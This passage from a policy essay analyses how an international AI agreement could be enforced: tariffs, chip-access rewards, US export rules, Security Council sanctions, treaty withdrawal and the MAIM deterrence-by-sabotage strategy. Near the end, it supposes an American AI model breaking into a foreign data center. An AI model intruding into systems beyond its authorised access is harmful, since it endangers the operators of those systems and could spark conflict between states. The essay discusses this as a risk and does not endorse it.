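When the club sets a target carbon price of $100 a ton, complying is so expensive that most regions prefer to pay the tariff. The tariff also hurts less because few members are left to charge it. With moderate tariffs, the average carbon price was lower when the club aimed for $100 than for $50.

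### Which assumptions carry over to AI

More burdensome rules probably need larger penalties in AI too. A small penalty might be enough to make a country report AI incidents, which is a small burden, but a halt to frontier training would need a far larger one. In Nordhaus's example, the 4% tariff costs the United States $15.6 billion a year in trade if it stays out. American companies spend many times that on data centers, so a government that sees AI leadership as decisive would pay the tariff.

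Nordhaus also assumed that governments would change trade law to forbid retaliation, which is unrealistic for AI. In October 2025 China answered new American trade restrictions with broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and suspended them only after the two countries reached a truce.

The biggest difference is that a single developer outside an AI club could cause a catastrophe by itself. In Nordhaus's climate model, each ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm, so a club that covers most emissions prevents most of the avoidable damage. Nordhaus acknowledged that his model has no catastrophic threshold, and that such a threshold could make coalitions unstable. A tariff that brought in 14 of the 15 regions would succeed for the climate, but it might fail for AI if the missing region were the United States or China.

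### Chips as a reward

Access to advanced chips may be worth more to a government than low tariffs, because the United States and a few of its partners control the main steps in making them. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only compliant states could buy these chips. Belfield also suggested using the same reward within each country, where a government could bar a company from building up a large stock of chips until the company accepted oversight. The reward lasts beyond training because developers also need chips to run their models.

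The United States could use this leverage against almost anyone, but other countries would find it hard to use against the United States. In theory, the Dutch government could stop the sale of chipmaking machines and South Korea could stop the sale of memory chips, but both countries rely on American military protection.

The US government once planned something similar to a reward system. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world's countries into tiers with different access to chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. A new rule formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce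 Department that licenses exports.)

### What American controls are for

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and closes a gap in the export controls on China that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centers without importing them. Exporters now need a license to send such chips to any data center that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with owners there. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^25 operations in roughly a year. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

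The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though many American-owned customers are exempt. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the US government cited a high risk of illegal shipments to China through these countries. Singapore had proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards two months earlier. Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of WAICO, now have another reason to consider Chinese suppliers.

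BIS (2026) said the rule would keep people from getting around existing restrictions and protect national security, while the United States promoted its technology for legitimate commercial use. These may be good reasons for the rule, but it does not reward safety, because a Chinese company would not gain access by testing its models more thoroughly or admitting inspectors.

The timing shows how the controls can reduce trust. The rule took effect on the day American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry had already said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed and had threatened countermeasures. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs to test the improvement in relations.

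The controls have also changed direction within a year. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began to judge each application separately, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the US government raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at about the same time. Chips can reward compliance with a treaty only if buyers can predict what will earn them access. Access would have to depend on an agency's findings, and the US government would have to give up some of its freedom to tighten or loosen controls for other reasons.

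### How much leverage is left

Chip controls slow the countries they target but do not cut them off. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little outsiders know about the trade. If those 140,000 chips had all been H100s in one place, they could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in three weeks.

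Since November 2023, sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have required a license wherever the subsidiaries are, and BIS issued guidance confirming this in May 2026. In the meantime, Chinese companies operating in countries such as Malaysia may have been able to obtain these chips (Quartz, 2026).

China is also replacing foreign chips with its own. A senior Commerce Department official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia. Even so, Chinese regulators that summer discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Offering chips has little effect on a government that would rather build its own industry, and each restriction gives it more reason to do so. Chips are therefore likely to be a better reward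 for joining an AI agreement in the next few years than later.

### The Security Council and the use of force

The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. A sanctions resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, which have the most frontier developers, can therefore block sanctions against themselves and any country they choose to protect.

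The Council has acted quickly against weaker states. It imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006. North Korea still carried out five more tests, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognize them. An AI agreement could use a similar mechanism against a third country if all five permanent members accepted it in advance.

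Force is the last resort, and MIRI's draft treaty to halt frontier training allows for it. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Using force can also disrupt the inspections it is meant to support. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium. Bombing a data center might be even less effective, since copies of the model could survive elsewhere.

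### Leaving a treaty

A government that doesn't want to cheat openly can usually leave.

| Exit | Notice given | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | January 10, 2003 | The next day, by its own account |
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | December 15, 2011 | December 15, 2012 |
| United States, Paris Agreement | November 4, 2019 | November 4, 2020 |
| United States, Paris Agreement again | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |
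| United States, UN climate convention | February 27, 2026 | Due February 27, 2027 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state that wants to withdraw to give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the Security Council. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Ten years later it claimed that only one day of the notice period was left. The Council did not impose sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

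Canada's emissions were well above its Kyoto target. Its environment minister said that meeting the target would mean buying about C$14 billion of foreign permits. Canada withdrew from the protocol sixteen days before the target period ended, so it never faced the penalty for missing the target.

The Paris Agreement barred members from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years, so Trump's first withdrawal took effect only in November 2020. President Biden brought the United States back in on February 19, 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. Trump began the second withdrawal a week after returning to office, and the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) records that it took a year.

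In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations and treaties, including the climate convention and the IPCC, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). Its departure from the convention takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to the notice published by the United Nations (2026). In early December 2026 the United States is therefore still a member, but it sent no official delegation to COP31. Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that Democratic politicians went anyway and promised a return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether that would require another Senate vote.

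The notice period for leaving an AI agreement should be long enough for other members to react. Three months would barely give them time to meet. A year would give them longer, but AI time horizons would grow tenfold in that year at METR's latest rate. The departing country could also spend the year lawfully buying chips and building data centers, then begin a banned training run on the day it left. A very long notice period might discourage governments from joining.

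Some duties should therefore continue after a country leaves. Under American nuclear cooperation agreements, the United States can demand the return of equipment if the buyer ends IAEA safeguards. An AI agreement could similarly require that chips a country bought as a member stay under inspection after it leaves. Giving notice of withdrawal could also trigger extra inspections and immediately stop further deliveries. The departing government might still expel the inspectors, but the other members would then learn of the danger before the notice period ended.

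### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect rival governments to restrain each other without any institution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A country close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and everyone might suffer if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and knowing this, no government would rush ahead.

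A rival might escalate its sabotage in steps, first spying on the project, then secretly corrupting its training runs, then openly launching cyberattacks on its data centers and power supply, and finally bombing them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the major powers were already in roughly this position. They wanted governments to make it more stable by explaining which actions they would respond to, building data centers far from cities, and agreeing on some inspections.

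The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Critics point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a government to act before the danger appears, based on intelligence about work inside a computer. The government may start a war over an ordinary model if it acts too soon, or find that its rival has already won if it waits too long. Better algorithms make the timing harder to judge, because the size of a training run is no longer a good measure of the resulting model's ability.

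Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. Developers can keep backups and spread their work across many sites, so an attack might delay a project by only a few months, and the attacker would have to keep attacking. Each attack on a nuclear-armed country would risk escalation, and a government that doubted its rival would take that risk might continue its project.

Supporters reply that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. AI companies employ thousands of people and have struggled to protect their secrets, so foreign intelligence services probably know a good deal about their work. Governments could also agree on a clearer warning sign than computing power, such as AI systems doing AI research with almost no human involvement. Even an uncertain threat of sabotage might make a government hesitate to start a crash program. They add that governments will consider sabotage whether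 or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to discuss limits on it beforehand.

That last reply is persuasive, but it supports some form of agreement. The incidents of 2026 add a danger that the 2025 strategy did not have to address. An American model that broke into a Chinese data center by accident would look much like the first step of a sabotage campaign, and Chinese officials might have only hours to decide which it was. They could ask the American government what had happened through the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, but without inspectors or shared records, they would have to take the answer on trust.
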